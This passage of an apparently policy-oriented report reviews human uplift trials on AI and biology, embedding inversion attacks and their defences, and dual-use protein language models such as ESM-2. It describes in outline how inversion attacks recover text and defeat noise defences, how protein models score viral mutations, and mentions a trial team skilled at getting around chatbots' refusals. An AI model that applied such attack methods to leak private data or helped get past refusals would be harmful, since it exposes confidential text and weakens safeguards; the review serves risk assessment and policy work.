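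## What do trials with human participants say about retrieval?

Experiments on models can show that a document supplies missing knowledge, but capability thresholds concern what people can do. A chatbot could answer every question correctly and still be little use to a novice at a laboratory bench. Researchers therefore measure uplift in trials with human participants. They usually assign people at random to work with or without an AI model and, ideally, the graders don't know who had one. The usual comparison is:

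uplift = result with internet and model − result with internet alone

Both groups in the trial could search the internet. The trial therefore estimates what a generator adds for people who can already search the web, but not what search itself adds.

Researchers chose this baseline deliberately. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that the company has to compare AI with "the most easily accessible alternative", which is the internet. Search engines will exist whether or not Anthropic releases its next chatbot, so the internet is a sensible baseline for judging a chatbot, but it is less useful for judging a new search product.

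### What the comparison group can use

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) define "the internet" in unusual detail in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, their report of a laboratory trial they ran for the research organisation Active Site. The comparison group could use web and image search, databases of scientific papers, online textbooks and YouTube, and could read discussion forums but not post on them. The researchers blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask an expert for help. They also blocked every AI tool they knew of that used a language model, including the AI summaries in search engines.

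Other studies also let the comparison group use search engines but not their generative features. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) disqualified anyone in that group who used these features. In their study of novices, Zhang and colleagues had the comparison group use Google's plain "Web" results to avoid AI Overviews.

These rules exclude text generated by a search engine but still allow its ranked results. Large search engines have used neural models to rank web pages for years, so the comparison groups were probably already getting help from non-generative models.

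### Five trials

The design of these trials has changed little since RAND, a US research organisation, published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). In all five trials below, the group with a model could also use the internet. Anthropic published the results of its 2025 trial in words and charts, and the group sizes come from the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025).

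| Trial | Participants | What the model group added to the internet | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | 12 teams of three | One of two language models | Experts' rating of a written plan, from 1 to 9 | 3.52 without a model, 3.30 with one; not significant |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biology experts and 50 students | GPT-4 | Accuracy of written answers, from 1 to 10 | Experts gained 0.88 and students 0.25; not significant |
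| Anthropic, 2025 | Groups of 8 to 10 | Claude with its safeguards removed | Score for a written plan | Much higher scores and far fewer critical failures with Claude Opus 4 |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Completing three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% without models, 5.2% with them; not significant |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Several language models and an AI research tool | Accuracy on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks | About 5% without models, just over 17% with them |

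The last row helps interpret the figure of 4.16 from the previous section, which is an odds ratio. The accuracies themselves differ by a factor of about 3.4.

On written and computer-based tasks, models made little measurable difference in the 2024 studies and a large difference in the later ones. Anthropic attributes the change to better models, but the early studies were also too small to rule out a moderate effect. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that researchers should use the early studies to design future ones and not treat them as definitive. In the RAND study, for example, differences between the teams probably mattered more than whether they had a model.

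The laboratory trial is harder to interpret. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but only nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Combining the results from all five tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit.

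None of these five trials changes the retriever or the corpus while keeping the generator the same. None has a group without internet access either, so they can't show how much ordinary search helped the comparison groups. They do contain some indirect evidence about retrieval.

### When the model does the searching

Participants with a model searched the web less than those without one, even though both groups had access to search. OpenAI's participants visited fewer web pages per question when they had GPT-4, and participants with models in Hong and colleagues' trial ran fewer web searches than the comparison group. Part of a generator's apparent contribution may therefore come from doing a search engine's job more conveniently.

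In Zhang and colleagues' study, the model group also had better search through Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report on what it finds. Participants used it on 37.5% of tasks, so the measured benefit reflects both the generator and its retrieval. In its own trial, OpenAI turned off GPT-4's web browsing for security reasons, but acknowledged that browsing and other tools could have made the model noticeably more useful. A company comparing the two trials would therefore be comparing different retrieval arrangements as well as different generators.

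Participants' opinions suggest that retrieval is only part of the benefit. When Zhang and colleagues asked which kind of help from the models had been most useful, 35% of responses named explanations of concepts and 25% named finding information. But an analysis of the participants' written work suggested that correcting major errors mattered most, followed by consulting more sources. The estimate for error correction was very imprecise, so we can't tell from this evidence how much of the gain came from search.

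### When everyone has the right paper

One of Zhang and colleagues' eight task sets comes closer to testing retrieval. The researchers gave both groups the published paper that the task was based on. People with only the internet scored 0.58 out of 1 on average and people with language models scored 0.53, but the difference was not significant. The model group did better on the other seven task sets.

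Zhang and colleagues suspect that because participants had the paper, they didn't need to search and only had to interpret it. If so, language models may help novices on other tasks largely by helping them find the right source. A good enough retriever might then provide much of the same benefit without generating anything.

The evidence for this is weak. Only about 15 people attempted the task, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions. They also didn't give the paper to the language models, which may have used other sources instead. Most importantly, nobody attempted the task without the paper, so the trial didn't directly measure how much the paper helped.

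Other results from the same study suggest that finding documents isn't enough. The largest gap between the groups was on a programming task, where people with models scored 0.78 and people without them scored 0.17. A retriever could find relevant documentation, but the participant would still have to write the program. Language models that attempted the virology task by themselves also managed without the paper. They consistently found suitable literature with ordinary web access, so a specialised retriever might have added little.

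The RAND study offers a similar clue. Its highest-scoring team was an extra one, outside the main comparison, whose members were skilled at getting around chatbots' refusals. Mouton and colleagues attributed the team's strong biology score mainly to careful reading of academic papers, not to its language model. A member of another team said the model saved time but offered nothing beyond the literature. These observations suggest that access to good documents can matter more than a weak generator.

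But the top team's overall score of 5.24 is probably too high. Only four experts rated its plan, instead of the usual eight, and they skipped the formal discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would have put the team's score below the 5.11 of the best team in the main comparison. The models also date from 2023, and one of them refused so many questions that its users often went back to Google.

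### A trial with four groups

To separate the two contributions, researchers would need four groups:

- ordinary search without a generator (A)
- improved search without a generator (B)
- ordinary search with a generator (C)
- improved search with the same generator (D)

B − A measures how much the better retriever adds for a person working without a generator, and D − C measures how much it adds for a person who has one. Researchers make the same comparisons when they swap retrievers in benchmarks for AI agents, but here people do the tasks.

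The tasks should be harmless but difficult. For example, participants could try to work out why an imaginary greenhouse crop is failing, using a large collection of agricultural papers. All four groups would search the same collection, and the researchers would turn off the generator's built-in web search. Otherwise group C could have better search than group A, and the trial would have the same problem as Zhang and colleagues' study.

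The documents should help participants find an answer without simply containing it. A few people in Zhang and colleagues' study found questions from two of the benchmarks posted online in full. In its Claude Opus 4 report, Anthropic noted a similar problem with some of its automated tests, which were meant to measure reasoning about new problems. Models could score very highly by searching the literature or remembering it. If improved search merely found an answer key, group B would do well for a reason that wouldn't apply to a real task.

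The table shows four possible outcomes with invented success rates.

| Possible outcome | A: ordinary search | B: improved search | C: ordinary search and generator | D: improved search and generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The retriever helps people with or without a generator | 20% | 35% | 40% | 55% |
| The retriever helps only through the generator | 20% | 21% | 40% | 55% |
| The retriever can replace the generator | 20% | 38% | 40% | 41% |
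| The retriever adds almost nothing | 20% | 21% | 40% | 41% |

The case for counting retrievers separately depends on B − A, the gain from improved search alone. In the first outcome, improved search raises success by 15 points without any generator, so a company that tested only generators would miss that gain. The third outcome supports separate assessment even more strongly, because improved search adds 18 points and the generator adds 20. A company concerned by a 20-point gain would find it hard to justify ignoring an 18-point gain.

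The second outcome would not support a separate threshold for retrievers. Improved search barely helps people working without a generator, but it raises the figure for those using one from 40% to 55%. A company should then test the generator with the best available search and assign the combined result to the generator. In the fourth outcome, it could leave the retriever out of the assessment with little loss.

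A clear gain for group B would show that the retriever could help people complete a difficult task, but not that it was dangerous. The company would still have to judge whether the same help would matter for a harmful task. A lack of laboratory skill could remain an obstacle, as it did for most of Hong and colleagues' participants.

The trial would also have to be larger than the one by Hong and colleagues, who recruited 153 people. With the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), researchers would need about 135 people per group, or 540 across all four groups, to detect the difference between 20% and 35%. Showing that a retriever helps more with a generator than without one, as in the second outcome, would take about 325 people per group, or 1,300 in total.

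Researchers could reduce these numbers by having each person complete several tasks under different conditions, as ten of Zhang and colleagues' participants did. They could also score partial progress. In Hong and colleagues' trial, a larger share of the model group completed 21 of the 22 tracked steps, although the group did no better on the main outcome. Researchers who recorded only complete success might miss a similar benefit from better search.

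### The expert collection

Ordinary web search is also a poor stand-in for a collection of documents chosen by experts. The web mixes reliable instructions with mistakes, many journal articles are behind paywalls, and a company's internal laboratory reports may not be online. A comparison group with a search engine therefore doesn't account for every kind of retrieval, and a specialist collection could provide substantial uplift that none of these trials would have detected.

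This criticism of the trials is sound, but a specialist collection might not help novices much. OpenAI reported that its participants found technical information about biological threats more easily than it had expected, and suggested that laboratory access and expertise were more likely obstacles. In Hong and colleagues' trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Someone who needs to see how a procedure looks may gain little from a better collection of papers. A novice might also struggle to understand the papers without a generator to explain them.

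A fair test would vary the corpus separately from the retriever. Researchers could give some groups the open web and others a collection chosen by specialists, while everyone used the same search software. If the specialist collection caused most of the improvement, much of that improvement would be due to the specialists who chose it, and limiting access to the collection would probably do more good than restricting the embedder. A better embedder would matter more if novices had the right collection but couldn't find what they needed in it.

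## What do embedding inversion attacks show?

Embedding inversion means reconstructing a text, in whole or in part, from its embedding. Researchers can now do this well for short texts. The owner of a specialist collection may want to control who can read it, but a search system stores an embedding of every passage, often in a database run by another company, and these embeddings can expose the text. The research results mainly concern confidentiality, but they also make it harder to say what counts as a non-generative component.

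### Why the words survive

An embedding has plenty of room for wording. The Gradient's *Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?* considers a sentence of 32 tokens that an embedder turns into 768 numbers. At 32 bits per number, the embedding takes up

768 × 32 = 24,576 bits

Picking one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 15 bits, so the 32-token sentence needs about 480 bits, or 2% of that space.

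An embedding can have room for a text's wording without containing it. But embedders learn to place a question near the passage that answers it, and exact names and terms help with that. Ordinary contrastive training also doesn't penalize an embedder for preserving wording as well as meaning. Sentences with almost the same meaning therefore get similar but rarely identical embeddings. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) found no evidence that different texts sharing an embedding was a problem in practice.

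A generator trained separately on many texts paired with their embeddings can learn what the small differences between embeddings mean. It can then produce a text for an embedding it hasn't seen before. A single guess usually captures the topic and some of the words. Morris and colleagues recovered much more of the text by having the generator revise its guess several times, using the embedding of each attempt as feedback. In one example, from a Wikipedia article about a German glass artist, the first attempt had the right name but the wrong birth date and birthplace, and the fourth matched the original exactly. The generator had only about 235 million parameters, so it is unlikely to have already memorized these details.

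### From loose words to whole sentences

Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, recovered only 50% to 70% of the words in a text from its embedding, without their order. They could also often identify who had written a sentence, given 10 to 50 labelled sentences from each author. Embeddings can therefore reveal things about a text that have little to do with its meaning.

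Three years later, Morris and colleagues recovered whole sentences. They tested the open embedder GTR-base and OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. In the table, word overlap ignores word order, and 100 is a perfect score.

| Embedder and text | Typical length | Recovered exactly | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, Wikipedia | 32 tokens | 92.0% | 99 |
| OpenAI, web passages | 32 tokens | 60.9% | 96 |
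| OpenAI, web passages | 81 tokens | 8.0% | 84 |
| GTR-base, clinical notes | Up to 32 tokens | 26.0% | 81 |

Exact recovery becomes much less common as texts get longer. An embedding has a fixed size, so it can hold only a limited amount of text, but the method fails long before the 24,576 bits are full. Morris and colleagues tested nothing longer than 128 tokens, though many embedders accept thousands.

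An inexact reconstruction can still reveal private information. The researchers recovered 89% of the full names in the clinical notes, though they reconstructed only about a quarter of the notes exactly. The notes contained invented names in place of the patients' real ones.

In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis and Langerak (2025) reran the published inversion models and confirmed the main result, with 94% exact recovery instead of 92%. The method looked less robust on a set of biomedical texts, where its BLEU score, which measures overlapping sequences of words on a scale from 0 to 100, was 8.6 instead of the original 22.8. A model trained for texts of up to 128 tokens also did badly on short ones, recovering 4.8% of 32-token texts exactly from their OpenAI embeddings. Morris and colleagues had used a different model for the 60.9% above and never released it, so the lower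 figure isn't a failed replication.

The reproduction study also tested inversion on passwords, which have little or no meaning to preserve. The inversion model for OpenAI's embedder recovered 36% of easy passwords and 4% of hard ones without special training on passwords. This is good evidence that embeddings preserve spelling as well as meaning.

Later methods need less access to the system under attack. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) avoids training a new inversion model for each embedder, but mainly recovers the key meaning of a text. *ALGEN* (2025) reports partial recovery from OpenAI embeddings with only 1,000 leaked samples, scoring just over 41 out of 100 for words recovered in the right order.

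*Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) compared the published methods and found that all of them need either access to the embedder or some leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. That requirement is a weak safeguard, since companies sell popular embedders to anyone. Keeping the choice of embedder secret may not help much either, because the paper also showed that an outsider can identify the embedder from a list of candidates by looking at which documents a search system returns. But to reconstruct a document, the attacker must also obtain its embedding.

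### A test on commercial embedders

*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to newer commercial embedders from OpenAI and Mistral, with GTR-base for comparison. It used 800 texts in each of five categories, all 60 to 80 characters long, or about one short sentence. The table shows how many texts the method recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

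| Type of text | GTR-base | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 47.4% | 31.6% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 24.5% | 18.5% |
| Reworded general instructions | 8.1% | 19.8% | 12.6% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 14.4% | 9.9% |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0% | 9.8% | 7.0% |

The health-related texts were questions and requests that someone might type into a chatbot, not patient records. Many may have used stock phrases that a generator can easily predict, such as "What are the symptoms of". Elaasar and Lopes didn't run the generator without the embeddings, so we can't tell how much of the 47.4% depended on them. They also trained each inversion model only once.

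In another respect, the figures may be too low, because an attacker who put in more effort would probably recover more. Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of Wikipedia passages from GTR-base, compared with 9.0% here. They trained their inversion model on Wikipedia and allowed up to 50 rounds of revision with a wide search, whereas Elaasar and Lopes trained theirs on general web passages and allowed five rounds without that search. The test shows that current commercial embeddings leak short texts, but it is a poor basis for ranking the companies' embedders by privacy.

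### What defences cost

A defence has to hide the text without making search results much worse. Researchers usually measure search quality with nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the results.

The simplest defence is to add a little random noise to every number in the embedding. In tests by Morris and colleagues, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 made search about 2% worse and cut the BLEU score of the reconstructions to 13% of its original value. Ten times as much noise made search useless. Seputis and Langerak instead rounded each number to 8 bits. This barely affects which documents are closest to a query, but removes some of the fine detail that inversion relies on.

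In *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) replaced each document's embedding with the embeddings of ten questions or search phrases that the document could answer, all written by a language model. Someone who inverts one of these embeddings recovers a question or search phrase instead of the document.

| Defence | Effect on search quality | Text recovered by an ordinary attack, compared with no defence | Text recovered by an attack designed for the defence |
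|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | About 2% worse | 13% | 78% |
| Rounding to 8 bits | At most 2% worse | 32% to 76%, depending on the collection | Not tested |
| Shadow queries | 4% worse on average, 18% on the worst collection | 30% | 37% |

The figures for noise and rounding use BLEU, while those for shadow queries use single-word overlap, which is more forgiving. When Feng and colleagues also used single-word overlap to test noise, an ordinary attack still recovered 43% as much as it did with no defence.

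The 78% comes from *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, in which Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained an attack to allow for the noise. It reached a BLEU score of 49 on protected embeddings, compared with 63 for the standard attack on unprotected ones. A standard attack trained on noisy embeddings scored only 19. Noise had looked like an easy solution mainly because earlier attacks weren't designed to handle it. Rounding could also prove weaker than it looks, since Seputis and Langerak tested it only with inversion models trained on ordinary embeddings.

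Shadow queries performed better, but they have drawbacks that search scores don't measure. A language model must read every document in advance, and the database must store ten embeddings for each one. The questions also reveal much of each document, together containing 48% to 80% of its words on average across the ten test collections. Anyone with secrets to protect should therefore rely on controlling access to the index and treat these defences as extra protection.

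### Leakage and uplift

Inversion can recover a document's contents only if someone already had the document and embedded it. Information theory makes this precise. Let T be the original text, E its embedding and R the reconstruction. If the attacker has no other source of information about the text, then

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; E) ≤ H(T)

Here H(T) is the amount of information in the text, and I(T; R) is how much of it the reconstruction reveals. Each step can lose information about the text but can't add any. A generator can fill the gaps with fluent guesses, such as the wrong birthplace for the artist, but these aren't reliable evidence of what the original contained.

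Inversion attacks show that embeddings leak information about their source text, but they don't show uplift. Suppose a company's index covers only published papers. Someone who stole the index could reconstruct parts of the papers, but they could also download the exact text. The stolen index therefore adds nothing over a baseline that includes the internet.

If the index covers restricted documents, however, such as a company's internal laboratory reports, stealing it could give someone information they couldn't find elsewhere. Any uplift would come from the reports, as it would if the thief had copied the files. Morris and colleagues conclude that embeddings need "the same precautions as raw data", and Elaasar and Lopes similarly recommend access controls suited to the source text. A company could easily miss this by strictly limiting who can open its reports but sending all their embeddings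 to an outside database provider, on the assumption that embeddings are only numbers.

Technical documents may be harder to recover in a useful form. In the clinical notes, Morris and colleagues recovered generic words such as "arrived" most accurately and specific medical terms least accurately. A technical report with the wrong terms or quantities could be useless. But a company would be unwise to count on reconstructions being too poor to use. Operators often cut documents into short passages, which are easier to invert than long ones. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also describes an attack that exploits connections between retrieved passages instead of treating each embedding separately.

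The index is what needs protection, because an embedder's weights don't contain the documents that its customers search. Keeping the weights secret therefore does little for a customer whose index has leaked. Such a leak also provides almost no evidence about whether the embedder belongs above a capability threshold.

### Is "non-generative" a stable category?

During inversion, the embedder still outputs only numbers, and another model writes the text. But together they form a system that generates text, and that system can do more than reconstruct the original input.

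*ctELM* (Ondov, Chang and colleagues, 2026) connected Llama 3.1 8B to an open embedder and trained the combination on about 190,000 clinical trial abstracts. From embeddings alone, the system could write an abstract, summarise a trial in plain language or list what two trials had in common. It also wrote plausible abstracts from vectors that did not come from any text, such as a point between the embeddings of two real trials. When the researchers moved a vector in the direction associated with older participants or with one sex, the trial described in the abstract changed to match.

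These invented trials are an exception to the rule that inversion returns only what someone embedded. They aren't good evidence of uplift, because a plausible abstract is not a medical discovery, and Ondov and colleagues didn't test whether the system helped anyone design a better trial. Llama wrote the invented trials using what it had learned from ordinary text and from the abstracts it was trained on. The embedder placed similar texts near each other, and the vector's position determined what Llama wrote about.

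Taken too far, this argument would make almost any component generative. A keyword search method such as BM25 also becomes part of a text-generating system when an engineer connects it to a chatbot, but nobody would call it a generator. It makes more sense to assess the combined system as a generator and call the embedder alone "non-generative".

A stronger objection applies to embedders made from language models, because their weights may still be able to generate text. *CLAMP* (2023) gave Vicuna, a chat model, contrastive training and then tested whether it could still answer questions. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 55.7% to 34.9%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model kept about a third of its advantage over chance. Its scores fell less on two other tests, from 38.4 to 32.1 on hard reasoning tasks and from 27.7 to 24.9 on questions that involve reading and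 arithmetic.

These scores understate what someone with the weights could do. The training stored its changes in a small set of add-on weights, and switching those off restores the original chat model, so an embedder released in this form contains a complete generator. If a developer merges the changes into the main weights, the original is harder to get back, but some generative ability may remain. Vicuna is an old model, and *CLAMP* covers only one way of training it. Embedders such as Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, whose developers also changed the way the model reads text, may have lost more generative ability.

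Some newer designs leave the generator intact. BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Vec-Gen*, argue that ordinary contrastive training discards the response the language model would have generated to a text. They train a few special tokens to compress the model's likely response into an embedding, and leave the language model unchanged. *Let LLMs Speak Embedding Languages* (2025) compares its embedder with others that it groups as "generative embeddings". In some of these, a language model expands the text before an embedder encodes it, so the system generates text even though the user receives only a vector.

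Whether an embedder is non-generative therefore depends partly on how people can use it. A customer who uses Gemini Embedding 2 through Google's service gets 3,072 numbers and cannot make the model generate text. Anyone can download the weights of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, so whether that model is non-generative also depends on what the weights can still generate, with or without further training. This difference matters most when an embedder is made from a generator that has already crossed a capability threshold. A developer that released such an embedder's weights without checking what they could still generate might be releasing much of the original model's dangerous capability.

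## Can a model that generates nothing be dangerous by itself?

A rule that exempted every model that generates nothing would exempt search components, but also scientific models that only represent or score molecules, genomes or proteins. Protein language models are the best argument against such a rule. They work much like text embedders, but some can make predictions about viruses that would interest both vaccine designers and people planning an attack.

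### What ESM-2 outputs

A protein is a chain of amino acids. There are 20 common kinds, so biologists can write a protein as a string of letters. ESM-2, a family of models developed at Meta, processes these strings much as BERT processes text. During training, the developers hide some letters and the model predicts them from the rest. ESM-2 learned from about 65 million different sequences, and its versions range from 8 million to 15 billion parameters, according to *Endowing protein language models with structural knowledge*.

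ESM-2 is an encoder-only model, so it takes in a whole protein at once and doesn't write one out letter by letter. For each position in the protein, it outputs a vector, along with a probability for each amino acid. Averaging the vectors gives one embedding for the whole protein. *Recent advances in deep learning and language models for studying the microbiome* explains that researchers can feed such representations into a second model that predicts a property of the protein. In *Embeddings from protein language models predict conservation and variant effects*, Marquet, Heinzinger and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to mutations.

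The probabilities are useful even without a second model. To score a mutation that replaces one amino acid with another, researchers compare two of them:

score = ln [ p(new amino acid) / p(original amino acid) ]

Suppose the model gives the original amino acid a 60% probability. A replacement with a 15% probability scores ln(0.25) ≈ −1.4, and one with a 0.03% probability scores ln(0.0005) ≈ −7.6. A very low score means the replacement looks out of place compared with the natural proteins in the training data, so it probably damages the protein.

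Doctors need such predictions because genetic tests find many mutations whose effects nobody knows. *Genome-wide prediction of disease variant effects with a deep protein language model* (Brandes, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) used ESM1b, the predecessor of ESM-2, to score all roughly 450 million possible single amino acid replacements in human proteins. A cut-off score of −7.5 correctly classified 81% of the mutations that databases list as harmful and 82% of those listed as harmless. These error rates are too high for a diagnosis, but the scores can help geneticists decide which mutations to investigate first.

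Researchers can use similar methods to anticipate new virus variants and prepare vaccines. Aharony (2026), in *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, cites a model trained only on sequences from before 2020. It predicted 66% of the common mutations that later appeared in the part of the Covid-19 virus that attaches to human cells. Predictions about how a virus might escape immunity are dual-use because they could also help someone make a virus more dangerous.

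### Training with and without viruses

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a protein model's ability to judge viral mutations comes from viral training data. They trained models with ESM-2's design from scratch in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, each on about 315 billion tokens. Some were trained on a complete standard collection of proteins and others on filtered versions. The narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11% of the entries. The broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8%.

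One of the tests compared the model's scores for many mutations with laboratory measurements of their effects. The researchers ranked the mutations by score and by measured effect, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The table shows how much this correlation rose from the smallest model to the largest.

| Type of protein tested | Models trained on all proteins | Models trained without viral proteins |
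|---|---|---|
| Viral | +0.196 | +0.071 |
| Other | +0.232 | +0.231 |

As the models grew, those trained without viral data improved only about a third as much on viral proteins as those trained with it. Filtering out this data made almost no difference on other proteins. The filtered model's correlation on viral proteins was 0.124 lower than the unfiltered model's at 3 billion parameters and 0.068 lower at 650 million. In the smaller models, the difference wasn't statistically significant. On the simpler task of predicting hidden amino acids, filtering reduced performance on viral proteins at every size.

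The averages combine very different results for different viruses. Six of the 31 viral data sets came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and these six account for more than half of the 0.124 drop. Retroviruses are also the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that the filter reduced the largest model's ability to judge mutations. They trained each model only once, and for fewer steps than the original ESM-2. Anyone with the model's weights and suitable data could also easily undo the safeguard.

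None of the tests asked a model to write a protein. The models nevertheless had an ability that grew with their size and depended on a small part of their training data, as dangerous knowledge does in the filtered text generators of O'Brien and colleagues. It appeared at a modest scale, too. The largest model's training took about

6 × (3 × 10^9) × (315 × 10^9) ≈ 5.7 × 10^21 operations

which is about an eighteenth of the line that the 2023 US order drew for biological models.

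Maiwald and colleagues measured performance on viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm. No benchmark yet converts a better correlation into an estimate of biological risk. The study therefore shows that a model that generates nothing can have a dual-use capability, but it does not show that ESM-2's capability has reached a dangerous level.

### How assessors rate biological tools

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a Global Risk Index for AI-enabled biological tools in September 2025. The project found 1,131 tools in eight categories and selected 57 advanced ones for detailed assessment (Zakaria, 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*). The assessors considered how useful each tool's capabilities would be for misuse, how mature it was and how easy it was to get.

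| Rating | Number of tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Red: action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: consider action | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action required | 29 | 51% |

More than 60% of the Red tools are open source. This makes restrictions difficult, since developers can't recall a tool that people have already downloaded.

There is no public figure for how many of the 13 Red tools generate nothing. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index doesn't disclose which tools reached the final assessment, so outsiders can't work out the number. The available evidence suggests that it is above zero. Two of the eight categories explicitly cover prediction, one of pathogen properties and the other of host-pathogen interactions. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, which describes a successor project,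 also reports that several Red tools have functions such as predicting mutations that may help pandemic pathogens evade immunity. A tool can make such predictions without generating anything, although some of these tools may do both.

*Artificial Intelligence for Biology* (Ruiz Serra, Fortuna and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 480 biological AI models for the European Commission, found that capabilities were concentrated in predictive rather than generative tasks. The 13 Red tools may not have the same balance, because tools that design new proteins or genomes may be more likely to earn a high rating. But an exemption for non-generative models would clearly cover a large part of the field.

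A Red rating is also weaker evidence than a failed safety test. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* says direct tests would often be too dangerous and expensive, since they could involve designing a new virus and measuring how harmful it was. It recommends that governments instead regularly review published research for signs of dangerous capabilities. Aharony notes that RAND's observatory relies on literature reviews, and argues that researchers should measure more of these capabilities directly, using harmless stand-ins where possible.

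Few developers do this checking themselves. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models, mostly released since September 2024, and reports documented risk assessments for 2.5% of them and safeguards for 3.2%. More than half of the models with safeguards were frontier language models. Of the 253 models that developers adapted from an existing one, 58 started from ESM-2, more than from any other model. A decision about one protein embedder, such as ESM-2, can therefore affect many specialised tools.

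### Experts, laboratories and other tools

Mutation scores can't cause an infection by themselves. A user has to know which protein to examine and what the scores mean, and then make and test something in a laboratory. Brandes and colleagues say that running ESM1b took software engineering skills, expertise in deep learning and powerful graphics processors. They put their scores for human proteins on a website so that doctors and researchers wouldn't need any of these. A developer can therefore make such a model much easier to use without changing it.

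AI agents could lower the same barrier more widely. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), users of biological tools often have to choose a tool, prepare its inputs, interpret technical outputs and combine several tools. The Forum cites recent RAND tests in which agents could already perform initial tasks in selecting and operating such tools. It concludes that an agent and a biological tool may together have capabilities that aren't apparent when evaluators test each alone. The agent would supply some of the expertise, and the protein model would supply predictions that the agent couldn't make from its own knowledge.

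The predictions may not be good enough yet. NTI, a US organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, reported in its *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) that biological foundation models still struggle with cases unlike their training data, particularly the effects of viral mutations. Predicting those effects is the ability that makes a model like ESM-2 a concern. Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that ESM-2 is also weaker on viral proteins than other protein language models. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a summary of a report by the US National Academies, notes that biological models have limited ability to predict how pathogens cause disease.

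*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded from the literature of the time that neither language models nor biological tools posed an immediate risk, and that many studies claiming otherwise were speculative or had weak methods. Language models have improved greatly since then, so the conclusion about immediate risk is now less reliable. The criticism of the studies has held up better, although a lack of good studies is a poor reason for confidence that the models are safe. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues listed examples of worrying capabilities that biological models might develop, of which scientists had fully achieved and validated only one at the time.

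Restrictions would also hinder some medical research. Besides their use in genetics, protein language models can help develop treatments for the same viruses that worry biosecurity experts. Aharony cites one that was used to make antibodies bind up to 37 times more strongly to Covid-19 variants that had escaped earlier antibodies. Filtering out viral proteins would leave most other research unaffected, but it would make models less useful for developing vaccines and antiviral drugs.

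These are good reasons to rate ESM-2 as a low risk today, but they don't justify exempting models based on output type, because most of them also apply to text generators. Following a chatbot's instructions also takes a laboratory and skill, as the novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues discovered. Companies still set thresholds for chatbots because they are judging how much a model helps, not whether it could do the whole job.

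The need for expertise affects which threshold is relevant. A model that only specialists can use is unlikely to cross a threshold for helping novices, at least without an agent to operate it. It could matter more for a threshold on novel weapons, which concerns what a model adds to the abilities of people who are already skilled.

### Why this doesn't extend to every embedder

The EU's test for general-purpose models shows how a rule based on output can exclude biological models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a later relative of ESM-2. Both models learn to fill in hidden parts of proteins, but ESM3 can use this ability to design new ones. Its largest version, with 98 billion parameters, took 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train, over ten times the Commission's threshold. The test still doesn't cover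 ESM3, because it generates proteins instead of human language.

Qureshi and colleagues judge that ESM3 could ease four of the seven steps towards a biological attack. They stress that their assessment is subjective, and it concerns a generative model, so it is weak evidence about ESM-2. But it shows that regulators can overlook a model's subject matter if they concentrate on the form of its output. A test based on the form of output would also exclude ESM-2, which generates neither language nor images.

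For these models, the domain and training data are a better guide to risk than the type of output. Pannu and colleagues similarly recommend evaluating biological models by their capabilities, starting with those that could contribute to a pandemic. A regulator who looked only at outputs couldn't distinguish ESM-2 from a text embedder, since both produce lists of numbers, even though ESM-2's represent proteins and the embedder's represent text.

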